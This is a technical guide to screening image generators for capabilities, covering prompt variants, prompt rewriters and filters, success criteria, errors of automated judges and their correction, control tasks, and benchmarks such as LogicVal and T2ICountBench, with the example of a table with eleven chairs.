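# Prompt variation in screening image generators: how to test for missed capabilities and when to believe a negative result

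## What a screening test asks, and what a prompt can change

An image generator is software that makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Before people rely on a generator or decide that it needs a safeguard, they have to find out whether it can do a given task at all. They start with a screening test and use the result to decide whether to study the generator more closely.

Suppose a tester wants a picture of a round table with exactly 11 chairs, one of them red. She uses that description as the prompt, makes ten images and counts the chairs. Some tables have nine chairs, some have twelve, and one has eleven but no red one, so none of the images is right. (These ten images are invented, as are all later figures for the 11-chair table.) Ten failures from one prompt can't show which of two explanations is correct. The tool may be unable to draw the scene, or it may be able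 to draw it from a different prompt, such as one that places the chairs like the hours on a clock face, with twelve o'clock left empty.

A wrong answer about chairs matters little. But if the task were to draw a usable diagram for making a toxin, and a tester wrongly reported that the tool couldn't do it, the developer would have no reason to build a safeguard that the tool needs.

Elicitation is the effort to get a model to perform as well as it can. Without it, a screening mostly measures how well the tester's first wording works. Each wording of the task is a prompt variant, so the plain request and the clock-face request are two variants of one task. The same variant gives a different picture on every run because generation starts from random numbers. The seed is the number that fixes this random starting point, and a run can be repeated, at least nearly, with the same seed, prompt, settings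 and model version. The success rate is the share of images, from one prompt or a set of prompts, that meet the success criterion. It depends on the prompts as well as the tool, which people tend to forget when they quote it.

### From the typed words to the picture

A commercial image tool is a chain of programs, and the user's words have a different grip on each of them.

A filter checks each request before any drawing starts. OpenAI's report on its safety tests of the image model, *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), describes classifiers that refuse requests that break policy and a separate safety model that then inspects all text and images going into the generator. One description of a scene may pass these checks where another fails. A refusal doesn't show what the generator could have drawn, so a tester who counts refusals as failures is measuring the filter instead of the generator.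 Testers can tell the two apart by checking for a moderation error, which, according to OpenAI's API guide for developers, *Image generation*, can include a label for the stage of the block (input, output or, rarely, "unknown").

The prompt rewriter, a language model that expands or changes the user's text, comes next. OpenAI documents this step in a shorter page, also titled *Image generation*, which covers models up to gpt-image-2. The language model that calls the image tool automatically revises the prompt, and the tool returns the new text in a field named `revised_prompt`. In OpenAI's example, the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf, which leaves open who has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals look cute and friendly. The rewriter resolved an ambiguity that the user may not have noticed. If the user had wanted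 the scarf on the cat, the generator would have appeared to fail even though it followed the revised prompt. The user's wording can limit what the rewriter decides, but it doesn't fix the final text.

The generator works on numbers, so a text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and converts them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning in context. The wording determines what goes into the encoder but can't recover what the encoder loses. The encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion, an openly published image model, accepts at most 77 tokens, and software commonly cuts off the rest, so a red chair mentioned in the last line of a long prompt may be left out of the picture. Encoders can also blur which colour belongs to which object. Rephrasing the prompt sometimes avoids such a loss, but repeating the same distinction more firmly usually doesn't.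 If a single large model both processes the text and produces the picture, there is no separate encoder, but the model can still misinterpret the request.

Many generators work by diffusion. In training, engineers add random noise to pictures in graded amounts, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, which the seed fixes, and removes the predicted noise over a series of steps, usually on a compressed version of the image. The prompt enters at every step. In a common method called classifier-free guidance, the network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

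guided prediction = e(no prompt) + w × [e(prompt) − e(no prompt)]

Here e is the predicted noise and w is a weight. At w = 1 the program uses the ordinary prompted prediction. Larger values make the picture follow the text more closely but somewhat reduce variety. The user's wording changes only e(prompt). The rough layout mostly settles in the early, noisy steps, so the seed strongly affects how many chair-sized blobs form around the table. Later steps turn those blobs into good chairs, but no step counts them.

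Autoregressive generators build the picture as a sequence of image tokens, each a code for a piece of the image, much as a language model builds a sentence. The program draws every token at random from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and on all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole picture is therefore a product:

P(picture | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

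OpenAI's models before gpt-image-2 first produce image tokens in this general way. By OpenAI's figures, they use 272 tokens for a square image at low quality and 4,160 at high quality. OpenAI gives this description only for its earlier models. Each token depends on both the prompt and what the model has already drawn. If the first few chairs are too far apart, eleven will not fit, and plain autoregressive generation does not go back to move them.

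In either design, a tester would like to keep the seed fixed while changing the prompt's wording. OpenAI's guide lists size, quality, format, compression and background as output options, but not a seed. An outside tester cannot reproduce an image there, so she has to save every one.

A decoder then turns the compressed image or the tokens into pixels. In the usual designs, the decoder doesn't take the prompt as input, so if two thin chair legs merge at the far side of the table, adding adjectives to the prompt won't separate them. The user can instead ask for a view from above or a larger image, so that each chair covers more pixels.

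The last stage is a filter on the finished picture. It can badly mislead a screening, because the tester sees nothing even though the tool has done the task. OpenAI reports that Images 2.0, in its standard mode, generated 3,112 images from prompts the company designed to break its own policies. An automated grader judged 685 of them (22.0%) to be violations. The prompt and image checks together would have caught all but 27 of these, so an outsider who counted only the pictures that got through would put the violation rate below 1% instead of at 22%.

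### Rewriting and reasoning in current products

DALL-E 3, an older OpenAI model that Microsoft offered on Azure, already rewrote prompts, and customers could not switch this off. Microsoft warned that the rewriting was non-deterministic, so one original prompt might lead to many image variants. A developer who wanted a plainer picture added the sentence "Do not revise my prompt", but complained in a forum thread, *API Image Generation in Dall-E-3 changes my original prompt without my permission*, that the tool revised the prompt anyway. With such a tool, ten images generated from one prompt may come from ten different texts.

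The products of 2026 add more steps between the user's prompt and the generator. ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April, has a thinking mode in which a reasoning model can plan the picture and search the web before drawing. All users get the standard mode, but only paying subscribers get thinking mode, according to Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026), so two people who type identical words may be testing different systems. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation* includes a trial of both modes on one awkward prompt, a horse riding an astronaut, and both managed it. On OpenAI's policy-breaking prompts, however, 22.0% of images were violations in standard mode, against 6.7% in thinking mode (464 of 6,944, after repeated runs of the same prompts). OpenAI attributes the difference to training,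 because the thinking model turns such requests into safe ones. Screening in thinking mode alone would therefore have produced a violation rate less than a third as high as in standard mode, for a reason unrelated to drawing skill.

In September OpenAI followed with a new model and two API versions, Flare for most applications and Sunburst for detailed work (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026). Users in the forum thread *Introducing GPT Images 2.5 in the API and ChatGPT* soon noticed that ChatGPT with reasoning on would show an image and then replace it with a retry or an edit, which did not seem to happen in instant mode. OpenAI has not confirmed this in the thread. If they are right, the image a tester counts may follow a few hidden attempts, so her success rate per request is not a success rate per generated image. One subscriber could not tell which version the desktop app was running,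 because the data inside his files named version 2.0.

OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) announced the company's newest release on November 4, 2026. The model's API has a setting called complexity, which controls how much the model plans a scene before generating it. According to Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026), low values suit quick edits, and medium or high values work better for images with many elements or constraints. A table with eleven chairs, one of them red, is clearly such an image. A tester who leaves complexity on low could get repeated failures that rewording the prompt would not fix but raising the setting might.

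Google's image models, called Nano Banana, have changed in the same way. Google's *Image generation with Gemini (aka Nano Banana 🍌)* describes a default "Thinking" process in Nano Banana Pro that refines the composition before generation. By October 2026, Google's *Nano Banana image generation* listed Nano Banana 2.1 as the main model and Pro for the most complex tasks. Both companies' models vary how much they reason about each image, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026). That comparison also mislabels OpenAI's low-to-max setting as a level of reasoning, while OpenAI's guide calls it quality. This mistake is easy to make, so testers have good reason to copy setting names from the request.

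A prompt rewriter may do some of the elicitation itself, so even a careless prompt may test the model fairly, but it may also reduce the differences between prompt variants. If it turns a short request and a long, careful one into much the same paragraph, equal results show only that the rewriter is consistent. Developers can avoid the rewriter that OpenAI documents by calling its image model directly, without a conversational model, though the complexity setting suggests that the image model now does some planning too. Testers should at least keep the revised text wherever the tool returns it, along with the mode, route and model version.

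### What "it cannot" may mean

People use "the tool lacks the capability" for three claims. The strongest is that no input produces the picture, whether text, a reference photo, a series of edits or a drawing. (Images 2.5 accepts sketches, so a user could draw eleven chairs and ask for a finished version.) A weaker claim is that no prompt produces it, though a sketch might. The weakest is that prompts produce it, but too rarely to be useful.

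Let p(x) be the success rate of an input x. "No input works" means that p(x) = 0 for every possible x, and "no prompt works" means that p(x) = 0 for every x that consists of text alone. "Too rarely" means that even the best prompt's success rate is below a usable rate, which the tester has to state. A prompt variant that reaches the stated rate is a working prompt.

Claims that a success rate is zero are nearly always false if taken literally. An autoregressive generator that samples from its full distribution gives every sequence of image tokens some probability, however small, so the prompt "a cat" could in principle produce an image of eleven chairs. When testers say that no prompt works, they mean that the success rate is so low that nobody will ever see a success, which is still a claim about frequency. A true zero is more likely to come from a filter that blocks every attempt, in which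 case the product lacks the capability but the generator may have it.

Whether a success rate is too low to be useful depends on the user. Suppose a model succeeds once in 500 images. An illustrator who needs a new table every hour would consider that a failure. But OpenAI prices a square, low-quality image from GPT Image 2 at $0.006, so 500 attempts cost $3. Someone who needs the picture only once and has a program to sort the results would consider that cheap. For harmful tasks, this second kind of user is the main concern.

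### One success against many failures

A single image with eleven chairs, one of them red, disproves both "no input works" and "no prompt works", provided that a careful judge (the person or program that decides whether an image meets the criterion) has checked it and the tester has saved the prompt and settings. Later failures do not change this. The image does not show that the prompt works often enough to use, or that the tool follows numbers. A generator that produces anywhere from eight to fourteen chairs, regardless of the number in the prompt, will sometimes produce eleven, and the tester would have to ask for nine and thirteen as well to find that out.

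Failures are weaker evidence than a success. They only limit how high the tool's success rate is likely to be, and only for the prompts that the tester tried. A prompt with a true success rate of 5% will fail ten times in a row about 60% of the time. Her ten pictures don't show how the tool would respond to the clock-face prompt, which she never typed.

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 for biological risk with prompts meant to produce images, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances. A bioweapons expert examined the results and found that, in limited cases, they were accurate enough that they might help. OpenAI published no success rate, and it didn't need one to decide on safeguards, which it set as if the model had high capability in biology.

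OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a different test. OpenAI took existing test questions for language models, told the image model to draw a scratchpad of reasoning and a final answer, and graded only the answer in the picture. Neither Flare nor Sunburst crossed the company's threshold for high capability. OpenAI kept the biology safeguards as a precaution, and the evidence supports that choice. An expert had already found infographics from the previous model accurate, and low scores on drawn answers, all requested in one format, don't refute that finding.

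## Defining the task and deciding what counts as success

OpenAI's two biology tests suggested different conclusions partly because one counted accurate infographics as success and the other counted only correct answers to test questions. A tester with a simpler task, such as "Can it draw a big round table with a red chair?", also has to choose what counts as success. If she chooses after seeing the pictures, she already knows which choice would produce a success, so she should write the criterion down before she makes any image.

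For the 11-chair table, an image succeeds only if the answer to every one of these questions is yes:

- Does the picture show one round table?
- Are there exactly 11 chairs in the picture, all of them at the table?
- Is exactly one chair red?
- Is every chair a separate and complete object, neither merged with its neighbour nor cut off by the edge of the picture?

Even these questions leave some cases undecided. A round table looks oval from the side, and it may hide parts of the chairs behind it. The tester might decide that an oval outline passes if the perspective explains it, that a partly hidden chair is complete if its back is visible, and that a red cushion doesn't make a wooden chair red. When an image raises a case her rules don't cover, she can add a rule, as long as she also applies it to the images she has already judged and records the change.

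Small rules like these can change a result. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained further by reinforcement learning. The trained version solved 20 prompts that the original failed, and the original solved 3 that the trained version failed. A second person then judged the same images and disagreed on five of the 55 prompts reviewed, each time about how to interpret a colour or a count. After the labellers agreed on written rules, the counts were 20 and 5. Bhatnagar had chosen the main comparison, the number of images and the settings of the automatic judges in advance, and recorded them in a time-stamped entry in a private code repository. A dated email to a colleague would serve much the same purpose.

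### How a looser rule changes the result

Suppose the tester makes 100 images from one prompt and scores them under four rules, each looser than the one above it.

| Rule | Images that pass, out of 100 (invented) |
|---|---|
| All four conditions | 4 |
| As above, but chairs may merge or run off the edge | 11 |
| As above, but 10, 11 or 12 chairs will do | 38 |
| As above, but any number of chairs will do | 83 |

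Two testers who apply different rules for success to the same hundred pictures could reach opposite conclusions, one reporting that the tool almost never succeeds and the other that it usually does. Both rules can be reasonable, because the right one depends on what the picture is for. The looser rule may suit a caterer who wants a picture of a large party table, but a seating plan for eleven guests needs the stricter one.

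*LogicVal* (Sam Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026), which presents a benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, for image generators, reports a real change of this kind. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 arranged simple shapes as the prompt required in 58% of its images if the total number of objects also had to be right, and in 83% if it didn't. For Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Nano Banana Pro), the figures were 85% and 89%. The gap between the two models is 27 points under the strict rule and about 6 under the loose one, because most of GPT-Image-2's failures were wrong counts.

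Partial credit has a similar effect. On *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a benchmark of 801 very hard prompts, the best image model scored 23.9 out of 100 when every hard condition had to hold, and 40.0 when each condition earned its own marks. Marking conditions separately helps to find which one fails, but it's a poor basis for saying that a tool can do a task. If the four chair conditions had equal weight, a tool that always met only three of them would score 75 without ever making the picture.

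### People, detectors and vision-language models

Researchers usually check other judges against people, but people need instructions too. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked three annotators per image separately whether it matched the prompt and whether it looked good, so that they wouldn't confuse the two. All three gave the same answer for 85.1% of the images, on prompts that asked for at most four objects of a kind. People will probably disagree more often about whether a picture shows eleven chairs. Putting a numbered dot on each chair helps, as does hiding from the judge which prompt produced the picture.

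An object detector draws a box around each object it recognises and names it, and a short script can then count the boxes. Detectors cost little to run and are consistent, but they work best on images that resemble the photographs they were trained on. The original GenEval benchmark uses a detector trained on photographs in which dining tables usually have chairs or people around them. Kamath and colleagues show it mistaking a newer generator's dining table for a bench and failing the picture. When GenEval came out, its scores for the models of the time were within about three points of human scores. By 2025 it gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 75.4%, while people gave it 93.1%. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on a method for controlling image generators, reports a similar problem. GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that GenEval's detector had failed and found that 190 of them met the request. GPT-5.5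 can also be wrong, but even half that number would be a problem for a screening, because a tester would have recorded those successes as failures.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about a picture in words, tends to err in the opposite direction from a detector, by passing wrong images. In Bhatnagar's comparison, the vision-language judge passed 95% of the images that people called correct, but also 19% to 35% of those they called wrong. The detector passed only 79% to 90% of the correct images, but no more than 14% of the wrong ones. The 35% came from images that another vision-language model had picked as the best of 16, so the remaining mistakes were probably of a kind that such models overlook. A chat tool that checks its own pictures and retries before showing one could cause the same problem.

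These errors were large enough to change Bhatnagar's conclusion. On the same 796 images, people put the trained model 5.5 points ahead of the original's best-of-16 picture, the detector put it 10.8 points ahead, and the vision-language judge scored the two almost equally. *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable* (2026) therefore treats a score as a joint property of the generator, the prompts, the judge, how the judge is used and the scoring rule. A tester who reports only the generator and prompts leaves out much of what produced the score.

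Vision-language judges also vary widely in how well they agree with people. *Order Is Not Layout* (2026) compares four of them with human labels on 2,400 outputs, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The lowest score was 0.47 and the highest was 0.81. How the tester asks the question matters at least as much. Hu and colleagues found that a vision-language judge agreed with people on 68.4% of 117 hard questions when they asked it directly. Agreement rose to 91.5% when they had the judge mark the evidence first, for example by drawing a box around every object and checking each box, and used a script to do the counting. This method is clearly better for chairs, because Bhatnagar's automatic judges counted reliably up to five objects but not six or seven.

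### LogicVal and the problem of subtle errors

LogicVal goes further in separating looking from deciding. Its scenes contain three to nine simple objects (cubes, spheres and cylinders) in eight colours and two materials, placed across four regions of the picture. The benchmark has nine classes of constraint. The easiest require, for example, a red object somewhere in the scene, while harder ones require that every cube has a sphere behind it, or that there are as many spheres as red objects. A program fills in 71 templates to produce 509 specifications. A logic solver, software that searches for an arrangement satisfying a set of formal rules, then labels each specification as possible or contradictory. Each specification has a short and a long wording, so a model that answers every request produces 1,018 images. The choice of wording made little difference to success.

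A detector finds the objects in an image, and a classifier labels their colour, shape and material. The program works out the objects' positions from the detector's bounding boxes and lists all these facts, and the solver checks whether they satisfy the specification. Neither the detector nor the classifier is used to assess whether the image matches the prompt.

Sam Abraham and colleagues compared this judge and some common alternatives with human verdicts on 3,887 images. Plain agreement would have been a misleading measure. Only about 3% of the images from FLUX.1-dev, one of the weaker models, were correct on single-constraint prompts, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people about 97% of the time. They used the AUC (area under the curve) instead. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct image gets a higher score from the judge than a randomly chosen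 wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUC = P(s⁺ > s⁻) + ½ P(s⁺ = s⁻)

Here s⁺ is the score of a correct image and s⁻ is the score of a wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the judge does no better than chance, and 1.0 means every correct image outscores every wrong one. The judge that rejects everything gets 0.5.

On single-constraint prompts, two methods that used the vision-language model GPT-4o reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.92 for the two weak generators, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. Their AUC was only 0.54 to 0.68 for the two strong generators, GPT-Image-2 and Gemini-3-Pro-Image. The solver-based judge reached 0.88 to 0.98 across all four.

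This happens because weak and strong generators fail in different ways. Weak generators leave objects out, deform them or draw the wrong scene, and a judge that registers only an image's overall appearance will mark these images down. Strong generators get nearly everything right but might put one sphere on the wrong side of a cube. Overall, that image looks the same as a correct one, so both get about the same score. A table with ten good chairs is the same kind of failure. A judge that did well on last year's images may therefore be close to useless on this year's, when the tester most needs to know whether the tool has passed the threshold.

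The comparison has weaknesses. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer vision-language models may do better. The reported success rates imply that the figures for the weak generators rest on only about 22 and 12 correct images. The human verdicts also depended on LogicVal's definitions. Two authors listed the objects in each image without seeing the prompt, which is a good precaution, but the same solver then turned their lists into verdicts. GPT-4o had to judge the images without the solver's definition of "behind". The two annotators also worked on different images, so their rate of disagreement is unknown.

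Kamath and colleagues report a much better result for one of the two methods, Soft-TIFA, which splits a prompt into small questions and combines the answers. With a newer vision-language model, it reached an AUC of 0.945 on their prompts. Those prompts don't include phrases such as "every cube" or "only if", and the images came from eight generators, some of them several years old, so many of the failures were probably easy to spot. The two results are compatible, but the lower one is the better guide when the tool is strong and the criterion is strict. A solver has limits too, because it depends on the detector, and overlapping chairs around a table are harder to separate than cubes on a plain floor.

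### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the tester knows how often her judge errs, she can correct the success rate it reports. Sensitivity is the share of correct images that the judge passes. Specificity is the share of wrong images that it rejects. If θ is the true success rate and p is the share of images that the judge passes, then

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts correct images that pass, and the second counts wrong images that pass by mistake. Solving for θ gives a correction that statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

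θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the judge for the 11-chair table has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and passes 8% of the images. The true rate of correct images is then (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. Out of 1,000 images, 40 are correct, and the judge passes 32 of them. It also passes 5% of the 960 wrong ones, which is 48, so 48 of the 80 images it passes are wrong.

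If the judge passes 5% of the images, the corrected rate is zero, because the judge would wrongly pass one image in twenty from a tool with no ability at all. With Bhatnagar's vision-language judge, which passed 19% to 35% of wrong images, a useless tool could look moderately capable. The bias changes direction as the tool improves. With the invented judge, the reported rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above. Screenings for rare abilities nearly always have true rates below 20%, where the reported rate is too high. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows the same change in direction for language models that label harmful posts.

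The tester has to estimate both error rates from images that people have labelled, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. The formula doesn't account for the uncertainty in these estimates. If she checks the judge on 100 wrong images and it passes five, the true share of false passes could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. At 11%, false passes alone would more than explain her 8%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses simulation to account for this uncertainty. It redraws both the data and the judge's error rates 10,000 times, applies the formula each time and reports the range that covers the middle 95% of the results.

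The correction breaks down with a poor judge because its denominator gets close to zero, a problem that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes. For a judge that only answers yes or no, the denominator equals 2 × AUC − 1. At an AUC of 0.54, the denominator is 0.08, so an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of 12.5 points in the corrected rate.

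A negative result is most dangerous when the judge passes nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on language models that judge conversations with automated agents, points out that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate unless there are independent human labels. The judge may be unable to recognise a success. The tester can check this with correct pictures from another source, such as a failed image to which she has added the missing chair by hand. This gives only an approximate measure of sensitivity, because a judge's error rates depend on where the images come from. Bhatnagar's detector, for example, passed 90% of the correct images from the trained model but only 79% of those from the original.

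An automatic judge is often most useful for choosing which images a person should check. If a person checks all 80 passes in the invented example, she removes the 48 mistakes and keeps 32 real successes. Dividing 32 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.80 again gives an estimate of 40 successes. At a minute per image, roughly what LogicVal's annotators needed, this takes her an hour and twenty minutes, compared with nearly seventeen hours to check every image. She still needs to check a random sample of the rejected images to find out what the judge misses.

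### Control tasks

Controls test the whole procedure, from the request to the verdict. The first control is a task the tool can surely do, such as a round table with three chairs, one of them red. It should run through the same settings and the same judge as the real task. If this control fails, the fault is in the tester's set-up, perhaps a wrong setting or a judge that rejects every table shown from above, and she can't yet conclude anything about eleven chairs. "A cat" would be a bad control, because it would pass even if the judge couldn't recognise a chair.

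The second control is a task the tool surely cannot do. LogicVal's contradictory specifications are a good example, since no picture can satisfy them. For the table, the tester could ask for exactly 11 chairs and also exactly 12. Tools usually draw something anyway. The models in LogicVal had instructions to return an empty white scene if the description contradicted itself, but Gemini-3-Pro-Image did so for only 23% of such prompts, and the other models almost never did. Any success the judge reports on this control is a false pass.

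This control works for a vision-language judge that compares the picture with the prompt. It doesn't test a judge that counts chairs and applies a rule, because the rule will reject every picture regardless of the count. For that kind of judge, the tester can collect pictures that a person has confirmed show ten or twelve chairs and have the judge score them against the 11-chair criterion. The pictures should come from the tool she is screening, because almost any judge would reject the crude failures of an old generator.

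### Refusals, blocks and missing outputs

Some requests produce no picture to judge because the tool refuses, a filter blocks the request or the finished image, or the connection times out. Each of these outcomes needs its own category in the record, separate from success and failure. If a tool refuses every request for a task, the tester should record that the tool refused and that its ability remains untested.

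In LogicVal, Gemini-3-Pro-Image returned 833 images, while each of the other models returned 1,018, so about 18% of Gemini's outputs were missing. Sam Abraham and colleagues say only that it failed to generate an image for some prompts, and they calculate success rates from the images that exist. They also had to distinguish missing files from blank white images, because a blank white image was the correct answer to a contradictory prompt.

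Suppose the tester sends 100 requests for the 11-chair table and gets 82 images, four of which succeed (these numbers are also invented). Her success rate among the images she could judge is 4 out of 82, or 4.9%. The product's success rate for a customer is 4%, because a customer's request may return no image. If the other 18 requests had produced images, the total could have been anywhere from 4 to 22 successes. If all 82 images had failed, she would have evidence of 82 failures, not 100. She can resend a timed-out request unchanged, but she should record both attempts.

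Images that the judge can't read need a separate entry too. Hu and colleagues remove a task from a model's score when their judge can't locate the objects, for instance because they are too small or overlap too much. This is fairer than an automatic fail, because an image with hidden objects can still be correct. But these removals were much more common for weak models than for strong ones (the rank correlation with the strict score was −0.92), so leaving them out probably inflates the weak models' scores. If there are only a few such images, a person can judge each one.

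## Writing the prompt variants: minimal, step-by-step, role-play and constraint-heavy

Once the tester has fixed her criterion and checked her judge, she can work on the wording. Most requests to an image tool fall into one of four styles. A minimal prompt is a bare description, a step-by-step prompt gives instructions in order, a role-play prompt gives the tool a role, and a constraint-heavy prompt lists conditions. She can write many variants in each style. Her prompt sweep is the full set of variants and the number of images she makes from each.

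The criterion stays the same for every prompt variant. If a variant mentions oak chairs and the tool draws eleven pine ones, one of them painted red, the image still passes because oak was never part of the task.

### Minimal prompts

> A round table with exactly 11 chairs, one of them red.

The minimal prompt names only what the picture must contain. It gives the text encoder little to lose or mix up, and it is the natural baseline for the other variants. If the tool has a prompt rewriter, the generator will probably receive a longer prompt anyway.

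OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* says that short prompts, descriptive paragraphs, labelled fields and tags "can all express the same intent", and recommends whichever format is easiest to read and update. The guide gives no figures, so this is a developer's advice and not a test result. If the advice is right, a tester gains little by turning a sentence into a list of fields, and her effort is better spent changing the description itself.

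There is a theoretical case against very short prompts. Developers now commonly train image models on long, AI-written captions, and a model tends to do badly on prompts unlike its training captions. *The Intricate Dance of Prompt Complexity, Quality, Diversity, and Consistency* (Zhang, Courville and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a toy experiment. The data were points on a plane, in four groups labelled white dog, white cat, black dog and black cat. The researchers trained one small diffusion model on only these two-word labels and another on only the single words, then gave each model the kind of label it had never seen.

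The model trained only on single-word labels did fairly well with "black dog". The model trained only on two-word labels did badly with "cat", and put its points between the two groups of cats, where there was almost no training data. The researchers measured the error with the KL divergence, which is 0 when the generated points have the same distribution as the real ones. At a guidance weight of 3, the error was 0.93 for "black dog" and 23.78 for "cat". At a weight of 1, which means no extra guidance, the errors were 1.51 and 1.20, so the large error for "cat" appeared only when guidance exaggerated the effect of the label.

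The mathematics explains the difference. For each noisy picture x and label c, a diffusion model learns a direction s(x | c) that makes x look more like a typical c. To follow a specific label, it can approximately add up the directions for the parts:

s(x | black dog) ≈ s(x) + [s(x | black) − s(x)] + [s(x | dog) − s(x)]

For a general label, the correct direction is a weighted average of the specific ones:

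s(x | cat) = a × s(x | black cat) + (1 − a) × s(x | white cat)

Here a = p(x | black cat) / [p(x | black cat) + p(x | white cat)], which measures how much better the noisy picture already fits a black cat than a white one. The model never learns these probabilities, so it may move toward a point halfway between the two.

Being too general is mainly a problem for prompts of one or two words. "A round table with exactly 11 chairs, one of them red" is eleven words long, so it is unlikely to be too general. The tester should still include a few longer descriptions, in case the image generator was trained on long captions.

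### Step-by-step prompts

> Draw a round table seen from above. Next, place one chair at each hour from one to eleven, as on a clock face, and leave twelve o'clock empty. There are 11 chairs in all. Finally, make the chair at six o'clock red.

People borrowed the step-by-step style from language models, where it often helps for a reason that doesn't apply to image generators. A language model writes one token at a time and reads everything it has written so far. If a user asks it to work in steps, it first writes intermediate reasoning r, drawn from P(r | question), and then an answer drawn from P(answer | question, r). The reasoning might include the line "five chairs on the left leaves six for the right", and the model can use that line when it writes the answer.

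An image generator without a reasoning stage can't write out intermediate steps. Suppose a step-by-step prompt asks for a table and then eleven chairs. A diffusion model uses the whole prompt at every denoising step, so words like "next" and "finally" don't make it finish the table before starting the chairs. An autoregressive generator does build on its earlier output, but it can't keep a written count of how many chairs are finished and how many remain.

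Step-by-step wording can still help a plain generator if it improves the description. In the clock-face prompt, the tester has already worked out that twelve hours with one gap make eleven chairs, and the prompt gives each chair's position. An instruction such as "think carefully about the number of chairs before you draw" leaves that reasoning to the generator, which has no part that could carry it out.

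But if a language model reads the prompt first, as a rewriter or in a thinking mode, it can work out positions for the chairs and pass them on to the image generator. It may do this without being instructed to, so it is unclear how much a step-by-step prompt adds. If the product offers modes with and without thinking, the tester can send the same prompt to both.

### T2ICountBench and four ways to split a number

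Guo, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models Cannot Count, and Prompt Refinement Cannot Help*, ran the largest direct test of this kind of wording. Their March 2025 benchmark, T2ICountBench, covers 15 models, including OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Its prompts specify from 1 to 15 objects of six kinds (fruit, humans, animals, shapes, furniture and plants) in a stated scene and style, such as "Generate 13 chairs on a wooden floor in a watercolor style".

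Five graduate students judged the images. Each model made four images per prompt and passed if at least one had the right number, which is a best-of-k rule with k = 4. The judges agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa (an extension of Cohen's kappa to more than two judges) of 0.58.

The models passed roughly 60% to 80% of the prompts for one to five objects, and 10% to 30% of those for six to ten. For 11 to 15 objects, 12 of the 15 models passed fewer than 10%. The best-of-four rule makes these rates higher than a user would see from single images. If every image had the same chance of success, a 10% pass rate would correspond to about 2.6% of single images being right.

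Guo and colleagues then tried four rewordings. They kept the scene simple and used every number from 1 to 15 with each of the six kinds of object, so each model had 90 prompts per wording. The table shows each template with "eleven chairs" filled in and the scene left out. The accuracies are averages over all 15 models and all numbers.

| Wording | Prompt for 11 chairs | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
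| Original | Generate 11 chairs | 42% |
| Multiplication | Generate 1 times 11 chairs | 26% |
| Addition | Generate 5 plus 6 chairs | 23% |
| Grid | Generate 11 chairs, with a 1 row 11 column grid | 34% |
| Position | Generate 5 chairs on the left, 6 chairs on the right | 20% |

Testing four rewording templates on 15 models gave 60 pairs, and in 57 of them the model did worse than with the original prompt. The worst case was Doubao, a ByteDance model, which fell from 48% to 8% when the prompt split the objects between left and right. The three exceptions were gains of one or two percentage points, which is one or two prompts out of 90. Results this one-sided are very unlikely to be chance, so the templates clearly lowered these models' scores.

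The title says that prompt refinement "cannot help", which goes well beyond what the experiment shows. Each idea was tested with only one template, so the results can't separate the idea from its wording. "5 plus 6 chairs" is an odd way to describe a picture, and probably few captions contain sums. The models often seemed to treat "6 + 6" as just six. The experiment didn't test "eleven chairs, five on the left and six on the right", which uses the same split but states the total.

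Omitting the total may explain much of the drop in performance. The original prompt states the total, 11, but three of the rewordings make the tool calculate it. Only the grid template keeps the total, and its performance dropped the least. This isn't proof, since the grid differs from the other wordings in more than one way, but it suggests stating the total in every variant, which is easy to do.

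Prime numbers are another problem, because Guo and colleagues split a number into two factors and a prime has only itself and 1. Six of the 15 numbers are prime, including 11 and 13, so prompts for thirteen objects used the wording "1 times 13". This is as awkward as any other split number but lacks the possible benefit.

The averages also hide the hard cases that a screening is meant to test. Most of the 42% must come from small numbers, because the models rarely passed on large ones. Splitting three chairs into "1 plus 2" can only make the prompt more confusing, and a rewording that ruined the easy prompts would lower the average even if it helped a little at eleven. The averages also don't show whether a rewording solved prompts that the original failed. Suppose the original solves 38 of the 90 prompts and the grid wording solves 31, including 10 that the original failed (invented figures).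 A tester who tries both will solve 48, so a wording that is worse on average can still belong in the sweep. Some of the extra successes would come from making more images, so the fair comparison is with a second batch from the original prompt.

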